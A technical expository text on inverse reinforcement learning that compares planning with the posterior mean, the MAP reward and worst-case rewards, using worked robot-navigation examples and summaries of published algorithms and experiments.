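Planning with the mean reward ignores the spread of the posterior, yet capturing that uncertainty is one of the main reasons to compute a posterior. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. Their robot trains on grass and dirt and later encounters lava, for which the written reward is not a reliable guide. They point out that maximising expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had inferred, so they plan for bad cases instead.

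Whether ignoring spread is a fault depends on what the rewards measure. If they already include everything the user cares about, including any extra aversion to disaster, then a 1% chance of -260 is as bad as a certain -2.6, and the mean is the right measure to use. But the learner inferred these rewards from an expert's ordinary choices among grass, dirt and longer paths, which give little reason to trust the size of a number like -260.

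Good and bad luck tend to cancel over many trips when the chances are independent, as with a wheel that sometimes slips. This is a common defence of averaging, but it doesn't apply to uncertainty about w, because w is the same on every trip. If the robot with the original posterior takes route B 1,000 times, its total return will be -5,000, -7,000 or -25,000. The chance of -25,000 is 10%, the same as the chance of -25 on a single trip.

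### The need for a common scale

The mean adds rewards from different hypotheses, so those rewards must be in the same unit. Adding a constant to every policy's return under one hypothesis doesn't affect the learner's choice, because the constant cancels when the learner compares policies. Multiplying the reward under one hypothesis by a positive number leaves the optimal policy for that hypothesis unchanged, but it can change which policy is optimal under the mean.

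Suppose route B is closed and the robot has only two hypotheses, each with probability 0.5. Either the unfamiliar terrain adds nothing or it adds -6 per cell. A designer might normalise the rewards so that the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The harmless hypothesis has weights of -1 for a step and 0 for the terrain, so it stays as it is. The harmful one has weights of -1 and -6, so the designer divides it by 7.

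| | Route A | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain harmless | -3 | -8 |
| Terrain harmful, original scale | -15 | -8 |
| Mean, original scale | -9 | -8 |
| Terrain harmful, divided by 7 | -2.14 | -1.14 |
| Mean, after division | -2.57 | -4.57 |

Route C is best under the harmful hypothesis on either scale. On the original scale, it also has the highest mean reward, by 1. After the division, route A has the highest mean reward, by 2, although the robot has learned nothing new and the best route under each hypothesis is the same as before.

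The original example avoided this problem because a step had a reward of −1 under every hypothesis. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert provide a common unit of reward only if β is known, and demonstrations from an optimal expert never do. If β is uncertain, the mean gives extra weight to hypotheses in which the expert is unreliable and the rewards are large, because larger rewards affect the average more. The most defensible remedy is to fix the reward of something whose value is known, such as time or fuel, and express other rewards relative to it.

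### When the learner can find out more

The proof took the occupancy out of the expectation. That step is invalid if the robot can learn about the reward while acting, because its later actions, and therefore its occupancy, then depend on the reward.

Suppose the robot with three routes could ask someone about the terrain before setting out. If it knew w, its return would be -3, -7 or -8, which averages -4.7. Without asking, the best it can expect is -7.6. Knowing w raises the expected return by 2.9, so the robot should ask even if doing so takes two steps. This gain equals the expected regret of route B, which is its average shortfall from the return the robot would get if it knew the reward. A planner that has already replaced the posterior with a fixed mean will never ask, because asking would lower its return and no answer could change its reward function.

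Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be central to addressing misspecified rewards. A robot that relies on cautious planning alone avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold as well as from lava.

A learner also needs more information when the expert knows something it doesn't, and the demonstrations won't show how to get it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two doors. Opening one leads to gold and a reward of 10, and opening the other leads to a tiger and a reward of -100. Listening at the doors gives -1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it always opens the right door without listening. A learner that copies the expert sees each door opened about half the time and chooses at random.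 Its average return before discounting is -45, compared with 9 for listening first and then opening the right door.

The demonstrations contain no listening, so the reward for listening can't be inferred from them. Vuorio and colleagues therefore ask the designer for a prior on the reward of a few exploratory states, expressed as a fraction k of the largest possible reward. They combine it with a reward posterior inferred from the expert and train a policy that depends on everything the agent has observed so far. In the experiments, agents listened more as the average k rose towards 1, and found the gold more often. At k = 1 they listened forever, because listening then earned as much reward as finding the gold. In a larger maze with images as input, a middle range of k produced about as much exploration as a handcrafted reward, while an agent without the prior began by choosing a door at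 random.

The expert's private knowledge can also distort the inferred reward. In another experiment, the expert often walked through an unpleasant state because it knew the better path was closed. When the learner ignored the closure, the reward it learned led to worse policies than when it inferred the closure.

The agent in the door puzzle learns where the tiger is but nothing about the reward. Vuorio and colleagues plan with the mean reward throughout, and the theorem still applies. Their result shows the value of gathering information about the environment. The puzzle becomes one about rewards if the robot can see both rooms clearly but doesn't know which one its user values at 10 and which at -100. Each room then has a mean reward of -45, so a robot that plans with the fixed mean enters neither if it is free to stay outside. A robot that can ask the user first, for a penalty of 1, gets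 9, as before.

The robot can still use the mean here, provided it recalculates the mean after every observation and accounts for future recalculations when it plans. But it must then plan over every state of knowledge it might reach as well as every physical state, which is far harder than solving a single MDP.

### Where the average comes from

Even if all these conditions hold, the mean depends on the prior wherever the demonstrations don't determine the reward. In the earlier example, all ten demonstrations take the detour, which puts no lower bound on the avoided cell's reward w. With β = 1 and a uniform prior on w between -10 and 0, the posterior mean is about -7.2. If the prior extends down to -100, the mean is about -52. A robot that could avoid the cell only by taking 20 extra steps would cross it with the first mean and go around it with the second.

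Lazzati and Metelli ask what a learner should do when it has no such domain knowledge. They divide existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods plan with any one reward from the feasible set, which works if that reward is the right one. They place MAP estimation and several maximum-entropy methods in this group. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over a bounded part of the feasible set. Average-case methods minimise expected regret under a prior, which, by the theorem above, means planning with the mean. Lazzati and Metelli consider the average a reasonable compromise between optimism and excessive caution, but they object to the usual prior.

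That prior gives equal probability to every reward function whose values all lie between -1 and 1. These functions fill a hypercube with one dimension per state-action pair. Lazzati and Metelli use a small environment to show how this prior favours some policies. In state 1 the expert can stay or move to state 2. State 2 also has two actions, and both lead back to state 2. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would give each a probability of 1/4.

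As γ approaches 1, the only rewards that matter are the three that the expert can collect forever, one for staying in state 1 and two for the actions in state 2. Staying is optimal only if its reward is the highest of the three, which has probability 1/3. The two policies that stay therefore have probability 1/6 each, and the two that leave have 1/3 each. The learner's prior makes leaving twice as likely as staying because state 2 offers two chances of a high reward. The bias can be even stronger when rewards depend only on the state. In another example from the same paper, a policy that alternates between two states is optimal only if both have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero.

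### A prior that favours no policy

To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli put limits on other quantities. The advantage of an action, written adv(s, a), is its Q-value minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. If V(s) is the optimal return from state s, then every reward function has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) - γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + adv(s, a), summed over next states s′.

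Their prior is uniform over the rewards whose values V and advantages stay within fixed limits. For an optimal expert, they also adjust the limit on V for each policy to cancel the change in volume when the formula converts values and advantages into rewards. Every deterministic policy then corresponds to the same volume of rewards. For the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts, they construct similar priors that give equal weight to all policies in which each action has at least some minimum probability.

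This neutrality makes the prior depend on the environment where the expert acted, although one would expect a person's preferences to be the same in a different building. Lazzati and Metelli reply that they don't assume the expert's reward comes from this distribution, and use it only to weight policies equally. But they show with an example that the equal weighting can fail in the new environment, where the learner has to act. The hypercube's bias also depends on the environment. If the transition probabilities are uniformly random, the hypercube weights all deterministic policies of an optimal expert equally on average. A user still has to decide whether ignorance should mean indifference between rewards or between policies, and I see no general reason to prefer the second.

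### The average reward in closed form

Averaging over a complicated region of rewards usually requires sampling. With these priors, however, Lazzati and Metelli give explicit formulas for the average, which they call the centroid of the feasible set. In the table, π is the expert's policy and K is the number of actions. The formulas leave out a constant and a positive factor, which don't affect the ranking of policies.

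| Model of the expert | Mean reward of action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a in s; 0 if the expert visits s but takes another action; 1/K if the expert never visits s |
| Entropy-regularised | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a given s), minus the log of the highest action probability in s |

The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. All three follow from the symmetry of the prior. The values V are spread symmetrically around zero, so they and the shaping terms average to zero, leaving only the advantages. In a state that an optimal expert never visits, each of the K actions is equally likely to be the best, so each gets 1/K.

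The centroid is safe to use in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that any policy that is optimal for it there is also optimal for the expert's true reward, if the model of the expert is right. The centroid is much less useful in a new environment. If an optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert visited every state, the centroid gives the expert's most likely action in each state the highest possible reward. A robot that plans with the centroid will therefore take those same actions under any new transition probabilities, which is equivalent to behavioural cloning with the randomness removed.

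In the two-button example, if the expert pressed x, the learned reward is 1 for pressing x and 0 for pressing y, so the robot presses x even after an electrician has swapped the wires. Fu and colleagues had already found that the entropy-regularised formula can fail in new environments, so they added the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. Averaging can't replace such an assumption, because it gives the learner no reason to prefer a reward that depends on the state of the room to one that depends on which button is pressed.

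### Estimating the centroid and watching it act

The formulas make estimation easy, because they require neither a model of the transitions nor any planning. For an optimal expert, the learner records which states and actions occur in the demonstrations and fills in 1, 0 or 1/K. The estimate is exact once the data include every state the expert can reach. Lazzati and Metelli show that, with probability at least 1 - δ, this takes no more than

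log(number of reachable states / δ) / p

trajectories, where p is the smallest chance that a single trajectory visits any given one of those states. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. With 50 reachable states, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 139 trajectories.

For the two random experts, the learner estimates each action's probability from its frequency and takes the logarithm. An action that never occurs would get a reward of minus infinity, so the algorithm replaces very small frequencies with a chosen minimum. This has a large effect outside the demonstrations, because every action in a state with no data gets the logarithm of that minimum, which is about -14 for the one in a million that Lazzati and Metelli use. The robot then treats unvisited states as the worst places it could be. That caution comes from the estimator, not from averaging,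 since their closed-form results for these experts don't cover unvisited states. The estimator for an optimal expert gives an unvisited state a reward of 1/K, which is higher than the reward for a wrong action in a visited state.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids on a robot that could move in four directions or stay put in a 10-by-10 grid. In the new environment, each movement action took the robot in the opposite direction, and in some runs certain cells were off limits. They compared the resulting policies with one that matched the expert's original occupancy as closely as possible. Under both kinds of policy, the robot tried to return to cells the expert had visited and repeat the expert's actions there. The occupancy-matching policy directed it towards the cells where the expert had spent most time, whereas the centroid policies treated all visited cells alike. When an obstacle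 separated the robot from some of these cells, the centroid policy for the entropy-regularised expert directed it to nearer visited cells at γ = 0.9 and around the obstacle only at γ = 0.99.

Copying the expert's policy directly produced largely meaningless movement in the reversed grid, and planning with a randomly chosen feasible reward produced behaviour that had little to do with the expert's. The centroid was at least recognisably connected to the demonstrations. But Lazzati and Metelli specified the expert's policy directly and did not score the results against a true reward. The simulations therefore don't show whether an expert who wanted to reach a particular place would have been satisfied with a robot that repeats the same actions when they move it in the opposite direction.

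## The most probable reward

Averaging can produce a reward to which the posterior gives no probability, such as w = -2.6 in the example of the three routes. A learner can avoid this by planning with the MAP reward. By Bayes' theorem, this is the reward function r that maximises

log P(D | r) + log P(r).

P(D) is the same for every reward, so finding the most probable reward doesn't require the integral that makes the full posterior so hard to compute. Maximum likelihood estimation also drops the prior and maximises P(D | r) alone. The two methods agree if the prior is uniform.

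With a finite list of hypotheses, the MAP reward is the one most likely to be exactly right. For continuous quantities, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) describes the MAP estimate as a limit of the best estimates under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under that loss, mistaking a reward of -20 for 0 is no worse than mistaking -2 for 0. The mean is the best choice when the loss is the return the robot forgoes.

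### Earlier algorithms as special cases

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that several algorithms that don't explicitly assign probabilities to rewards are nevertheless MAP estimators. Choi and Kim replace the Boltzmann likelihood with exp(β f), where f is any score for how well a reward fits the demonstrations. Each algorithm then corresponds to a particular choice of f and prior. In the table, the gap is the best possible return under a reward minus the expert's return under it.

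| Algorithm | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Minus the gap | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | Minus the gap, or minus its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The smallest amount by which any feature count of the planned policy exceeds the expert's | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the planned and the observed action frequencies | Uniform |
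| Maximum entropy | Log probability of the demonstrated paths | Uniform |

A Gaussian prior centred on zero is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights, a standard way to prevent overfitting. The table therefore covers much of what practitioners do without thinking of it as Bayesian. But the first two rows also show that the peak can be uninformative. Under the all-zero reward, every policy has a return of 0, so the gap is 0, and apart from sampling error no reward can do better. The loss function that the second row leaves out normally rules out this solution by requiring the expert to beat other policies by a margin.

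### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method in the last row. It assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. If θ is the vector of feature weights and f(path) the path's feature counts, then in a deterministic environment

P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Suppose three equally good paths lead to a goal, and two of them share their first step. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of 1/3. The Boltzmann model of single actions gives 1/2 to the path that branches off alone and 1/4 to each of the others.

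Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours some paths over others only as far as matching those counts requires. Finding its weights is a maximum likelihood problem whose gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the model's expected counts. If the expert drives more miles of motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

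The entropy measures uncertainty about the expert's path, not about the expert's reward. The method returns one weight vector and one stochastic policy, so it belongs with the MAP methods even though it is probabilistic. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for error in the measured feature counts penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which makes the optimization a MAP problem with a non-uniform prior.

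They tested it on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann action model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The held-out trips used the same road network, so the result applies to new journeys on familiar kinds of road.

### Climbing to the peak

Choi and Kim search for the MAP reward by gradient ascent on the log posterior. A fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so the best return over all policies is the maximum of linear functions. This maximum has kinks where the optimal policy changes, but Choi and Kim prove that it is differentiable almost everywhere.

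Each step would normally require solving the planning problem again. But the rewards that make a given policy optimal form a region bounded by linear inequalities, so the algorithm stores each policy with its region and plans again only when it enters a new region. This made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster, though it can still stop at a local maximum.

### The argument against averaging

Choi and Kim argue that the mean is the wrong summary because it averages over rewards that contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. The first action is optimal in every state when γ = 0.9. The learner sees the first action once in every state and has to estimate the two end rewards,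 which it knows lie between 0 and 1.

The mean reward makes the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state under a Gaussian prior peaked at the true values, and in the two leftmost states under a uniform prior. The MAP reward gives the right policy under both priors.

The Gaussian case is weak evidence for the MAP estimate because the prior favours it. Cutting the prior off at 0 and 1 leaves its peak at the true rewards of 0.1 and 1 but moves its mean to about 0.47 and 0.54, so only the MAP estimate started from the right answer. The uniform case is fairer, and there the disagreement comes from the Boltzmann likelihood, which leaves some probability that the expert made a mistake. If the learner is certain that the expert is optimal, the mean can't contradict the demonstrations, because the feasible set is convex and so contains any average of the rewards in it.

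Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grids divided into regions, each with its own reward. The learner had ten trajectories of 50 steps each. The table shows how much less return the learner earned than the expert under the true reward, averaged over ten data sets.

| Grid and number of regions | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
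| 24 × 24, 36 regions | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 regions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 regions | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 regions | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The paper describes MAP as consistently better, both in return and in the distance between the learned and true weights. That holds for the Gaussian prior, from which the true weights were drawn. With the uniform prior, MAP lost more return in one of the four settings, and its weights were further from the true ones in all four.

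The Gaussian columns are also puzzling, because no method can beat the exact posterior mean on average if the prior and likelihood are both correct. Here the expert was optimal, not Boltzmann-rational as the likelihood assumes. The mean also came from a random walk that may not have run long enough, so the experiment compares the algorithms used to compute the estimates as much as the estimates themselves. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) again found lower losses for MAP, but stopped the random walk after 20,000 iterations.

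The 2011 study simulated a car race with an expert who valued reaching the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1. Both methods overestimated the reward for speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for MAP. Too high a reward for speed creates an incentive to delay finishing. The expert reached the goal in 20.4 steps, the MAP policy in 24.8 and the mean policy in 33.0. Both methods recovered the right policy for a second expert, who preferred low speeds.

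All of these tests used the same environment as the demonstrations. They are decent evidence that MAP reproduces an expert's behaviour well, but they don't test how it behaves in unfamiliar environments.

### Probability away from the peak

In the three-route example, the MAP reward has w = 0, so the robot chooses route A, even though that route returns -43 if w = -20. Replacing -20 with -2,000 wouldn't change the robot's choice, because MAP uses only the most probable value of w.

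The choice can also depend on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose the designer splits the harmless case into three, w = 0, -0.1 and -0.2, each with probability 0.2. The mean moves only from -2.6 to -2.66, but the most probable value is now w = -2, where routes A and B tie.

### Where the likelihood has no peak

In the earlier example of an expert who took ten detours around an unfamiliar cell, the likelihood keeps rising as w falls, but only very slightly below -10. With β = 1 and the uniform prior between -100 and 0, the MAP estimate is therefore -100, whereas the mean was about -52. The demonstrations hardly support this estimate, since they are only 0.3% more probable at -100 than at -10. Lazzati and Metelli call methods that plan with one feasible reward "overly optimistic". That fits the choice of route A, but here the MAP reward is more pessimistic than the mean.

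In practice, a gradient method would never reach -100. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, it gets to about -8.9 after 1,000 steps and -11.2 after 10,000. Starting from -30, it stays at -30. The result depends on the starting point and on when training stops.

A Gaussian prior centred on zero produces a definite peak, but the peak's location depends on the prior's width. With a standard deviation of 2 the MAP estimate is -4.2, and with a standard deviation of 10 it is -7.0. The posterior mean for the wider prior is about -11, because it also includes the long flat stretch below the peak. A robot that needed nine extra steps to avoid the cell would cross it if it used the MAP reward but go around it if it used the mean.

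If w had no effect on any of the expert's choices, MAP returns the peak of the prior, and maximum likelihood returns the value the programmer started with, as with the robot that drove into the water. Choi and Kim's hierarchical method learns β and the prior's parameters from the data, so it is less sensitive to a badly chosen prior. But it still needs a prior on those parameters, and Choi and Kim centre theirs on zero, so a weight that the data don't inform comes out as 0.

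In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) encountered both problems with real driving data. They used the maximum-entropy gradient to train a neural network to turn laser scans into a map of driving costs, with 25,000 demonstrations from 13 drivers in Milton Keynes. Terrain that neither the drivers nor the planner visited produced no error signal, and a randomly initialised network filled it with noise and imaginary obstacles. Terrain that only the planner visited had a demonstrated count of zero and a positive expected count, so training raised its cost. As a result, obstacles appeared from about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrated trajectories.

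To address this, they first trained the network to reproduce a handwritten cost map, then refined it on the demonstrations. This reduced the average distance between predicted and demonstrated paths from 0.218 to 0.182 on their measure. The learned map also became less noisy, and the network learned that slopes are passable and stairs are not. The pretraining served as an informal prior, and it helped because an engineer had put knowledge into the handwritten map.

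### A peak that moves

For continuous rewards, the most probable value depends on which variable the learner uses to represent the reward. Suppose the learner is certain that the unfamiliar terrain has a negative reward, and writes that reward as w = -exp(t), where t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The densities of t and w describe the same belief about the terrain, but they peak at different rewards.

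| Estimate | w | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the density of w | -0.11 | A |
| Peak of the density of t | -1 | A |
| Mean of w | -3.08 | C |

A density is probability per unit, and a unit of t covers a much smaller range of w near zero than far from it. Converting the density from t to w therefore divides it by the size of w, which moves the peak towards zero. Here the robot takes route A with either peak. If the mean of t were 1 instead of 0, the robot would take route A using the peak in w (-0.29), route B using the value of w at the peak in t (-2.72), and route C using the mean of w (-8.37).

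Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) explains that the likelihood is not a density over the parameter, so a change of variable doesn't affect which model maximises it. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for MAP, a suitable change of variable can make any chosen value the most probable one, whatever the data.

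Averages also depend on the choice of variable, as *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) points out. The mean of t is 0, which gives w = -1, whereas the mean of w is -3.08. The return is linear in w but not in t, so a learner that maximises expected return has a reason to average w, but no similar reason to maximise one variable's density rather than the other's.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods differ in their choice of variable. Some work with rewards and others, like that of Bajgar and colleagues, with Q-values. In Lazzati and Metelli's two-state example, the expert can stay in state 1 or leave it for good. If the density over rewards is flat and γ = 0.9, the corresponding density over Q-values is ten times as high where leaving is optimal as where staying is.

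Adding error bars around the MAP estimate doesn't solve the problem. The Laplace approximation, which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes for reward models of language models, fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the log posterior at that estimate. In the terrain example, the approximation is exact for t. For w, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16 around -0.11, which nearly rules out values below -3, although their true probability is 23%.

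One proposed correction divides the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data depend on the parameter. This makes the peak independent of the choice of variable. But a reward that never affected the expert's behaviour has zero Fisher information, so the correction would divide by zero in the states where the learner needs help. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) develops a related correction using geometry.

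Qiu and colleagues doubt that the dependence matters much in practice, since people rarely change variables and have tuned their training methods to the usual ones. In one of their image-classification tests, standard MAP training reached 96.3% accuracy and an approximation to the most probable function reached 96.4%. But a classifier has labelled examples of every class, whereas the prior alone determines the reward of terrain that never influenced the expert.

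### Why people still use it

The main reason to use the MAP reward is that a single optimisation is often computationally feasible when sampling thousands of rewards is not. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), who infer preferences when the environment's dynamics are also unknown, chose MAP over full Bayesian inference to keep the problem tractable. With a flat prior, it became a convex optimisation.

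The MAP reward is also always one of the hypotheses, while the mean may not be. Suppose a household robot knows that exactly one of two rooms is off limits, but not which. The mean reward makes both rooms half forbidden, which is certainly not what the owner wants. The MAP reward forbids only one room, and even though it may be the wrong one, this can be more useful for explaining or predicting an expert's behaviour. For choosing a route, it doesn't matter whether the reward is one of the hypotheses, and the mean gives the higher expected return. In practice the ranking varies. When Brown and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with each reward, the mean scored higher in three games and MAP in two.

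The mean and MAP estimates converge when demonstrations are plentiful and identify the reward, because the posterior shrinks to a narrow, nearly symmetric peak. If the expert crosses a cell on one trip in ten and β = 1, the standard deviation of w is about 1 after 10 trips and 0.1 after 1,000, so the choice of estimate soon makes little difference for that cell. But for terrain that never influenced the expert, the estimates in the table above would still be -0.11, -1 and -3.08 after a million trips.

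## The worst-case reward

A worst-case planner, unlike one that uses the mean or MAP reward, ignores how probable each reward is and attends only to the lowest return a policy could get. It starts with a set R of candidate rewards, such as the feasible set or a sample from the posterior. If u is a policy's occupancy, the planner solves

max over u of [ min over r in R of Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) ].

Maximising the lowest return across the possible rewards is the maximin problem. In the three-route example, the lowest returns are -43 for route A, -25 for route B and -8 for route C, so the robot takes route C. It would still take route C if w = -20 had a probability of one in a million.

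### A worst reward for each policy

In that example, no candidate is worse than w = -20 for any route, so the robot could plan as if -20 were its estimate of w and still choose route C. This works only because there is a single unknown number. Suppose instead that a robot faces unfamiliar red and blue floors. It knows that one colour adds -10 per cell and the other adds nothing, but not which is which.

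| Choice | Return if red is harmful | Return if blue is harmful | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red route: 3 steps, 1 red cell | -13 | -3 | -13 |
| Blue route: 3 steps, 1 blue cell | -3 | -13 | -13 |
| Detour: 9 steps, no coloured cells | -9 | -9 | -9 |
| Coin toss between red and blue | -8 | -8 | -8 |

The learner can compute the mean or MAP reward before it starts planning, but not the worst-case reward, because that depends on the policy being considered. For example, the worst reward for the red route is the best one for the blue route.

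The coin toss has the highest worst-case return, but only on average. Any single trip returns either -3 or -13, so the detour is better for a user who wants to limit the loss on one trip. Over many trips, the average return approaches -8 if the robot tosses a coin before each trip. If it tosses only once and follows that result every time, it gets either -3 on every trip or -13 on every trip.

### The game and its saddle point

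The maximin problem is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy and an imaginary opponent picks the reward that makes it look worst. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents inverse reinforcement learning in this form. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't affect the outcome if both players can randomise:

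max over u of min over r = min over r of max over u.

On the right-hand side, the opponent moves first and picks the saddle-point reward, the one that minimises the best policy's return. In the example, this reward is -5 for each colour, halfway between the two hypotheses. The red and blue routes then return -8 and the detour returns -9, so the best possible return is -8, the same as the coin toss guarantees. The saddle-point reward is also the mean reward under the prior that minimises the learner's best expected return.

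A best response to the saddle-point reward need not be the maximin policy. An ordinary planner given the saddle-point reward might return the coin toss, but it might equally return the red route, which also gets -8 under that reward. The red route's lowest return over the original candidates is -13. To guarantee the maximin return, a learner therefore has to keep the policy from the game's solution.

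### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this game into a learning algorithm. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and they score a policy by how far its return exceeds the expert's. The excess is always lowest when one feature has all the weight, so the opponent has only k choices to consider. The learner can guarantee an excess of at least zero by copying the expert, and more than zero if some policy accumulates more of every feature than the expert does.

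Their algorithm is MWAL, which Choi and Kim reinterpreted as a MAP method. It begins with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for the current weights.
2. Compare that policy's feature counts with the expert's.
3. Shift weight towards the features on which the policy did worst relative to the expert.

The final policy is a mixture that picks one policy at random from all the rounds and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of k, so going from 10 features to 1,000 only triples the number of rounds.

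Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature counts, reproduced this behaviour. MWAL drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. It drove exactly the same way with no expert, which shows that the good driving came from the designer's knowledge that all three features are desirable.

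If a designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including its negative as a second feature. Doing this for every feature lets the opponent penalise any departure from the expert's feature counts, in either direction. The best guaranteed excess is then zero, and MWAL copies the expert, including the collisions.

### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single optimisation. A policy's excess on each feature is linear in its occupancy, so the whole problem is a linear program:

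maximise B, subject to B ≤ (policy's return) - (expert's return) for every feature, over all occupancies the transition function permits.

Maximising B makes it equal to the smallest excess. The resulting occupancy gives a single policy that randomises over actions, rather than a mixture of policies. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of MWAL took about 19 minutes.

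The faster method did worse in the highway experiment. Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies on 10,000 random weightings of the features.

| Expert | Expert's average return | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

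No policy can beat an expert on the feature for which that expert is optimal, so the best guaranteed excess is zero. Many policies achieve this, and the linear program may return any of them. MWAL happened to find better ones, although its theoretical guarantee is the same. The maximin criterion does not distinguish between these policies, because it ranks policies only by their lowest return.

### Demonstrations that limit the opponent

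Syed and his colleagues use the demonstrations as the standard to beat, but don't use them to rule out any reward. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), Huang, Wu and colleagues use them to limit the candidate set to all feature weights between -1 and 1 under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. They then maximise the lowest return across this set, without subtracting the expert's return.

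Their example has two routes. The expert takes the top route, which returns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route returns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are candidates, because the expert matches the best route under the first and falls short by only 20 under the second. A learner that compares itself with the expert stays on the top route, since the bottom one does worse under the first reward. Huang and colleagues' learner takes the bottom route, because its worst-case return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

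The learner checks whether a weight vector belongs to the candidate set by solving the planning problem for that vector. If the best policy beats the expert by more than ε, the learner rejects the vector, and comparing the two policies gives a linear inequality that excludes other vectors too. Huang and colleagues combine this check with the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a series of shrinking ellipsoids. This solves the maximin problem exactly in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice.

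Their faster algorithm is called follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round it adds random noise to the sum of all earlier rewards and to the sum of all earlier policies. It then finds the best policy for the first sum and the worst candidate reward for the second. The error of the averaged policy shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. MWAL's weight updates would be impractical here because they need a weight for every corner of the candidate set, and there can be exponentially many corners.

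Huang and colleagues tested this algorithm with an expert on a 10-by-10 grid that had four types of terrain. The learner had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that added a fifth type. It favoured the same familiar terrain as the expert and avoided the fifth type completely, unlike a baseline that gave the new terrain a random weight. The expert's behaviour contained no evidence about the fifth type, so the opponent could always give it the lowest permitted weight, -1. If that limit had been closer to zero, the same learner might have crossed the new terrain.

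In a second test, a cart had to balance a pole on a track with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow one to the right. The first expert had practised with only the blue block and kept to the right. A learner given only this expert's demonstrations stayed in a narrow range that avoided both blocks. The second expert had practised with only the yellow block and also moved to the right. When the learner had demonstrations from both experts, its range extended further right, past the yellow block. An additional demonstration can only remove candidate rewards, so it can raise a policy's lowest return but never lower it.

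### An opponent who can choose any reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) starts from an opponent who can pick any function of state and action as the reward. The opponent can attach an arbitrarily large penalty to any state-action pair the learner visits more often than the expert, and an arbitrarily large reward to any pair it visits less often. The only safe policy is therefore one that matches the expert's occupancy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, most pairs never occur in the data, and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them.

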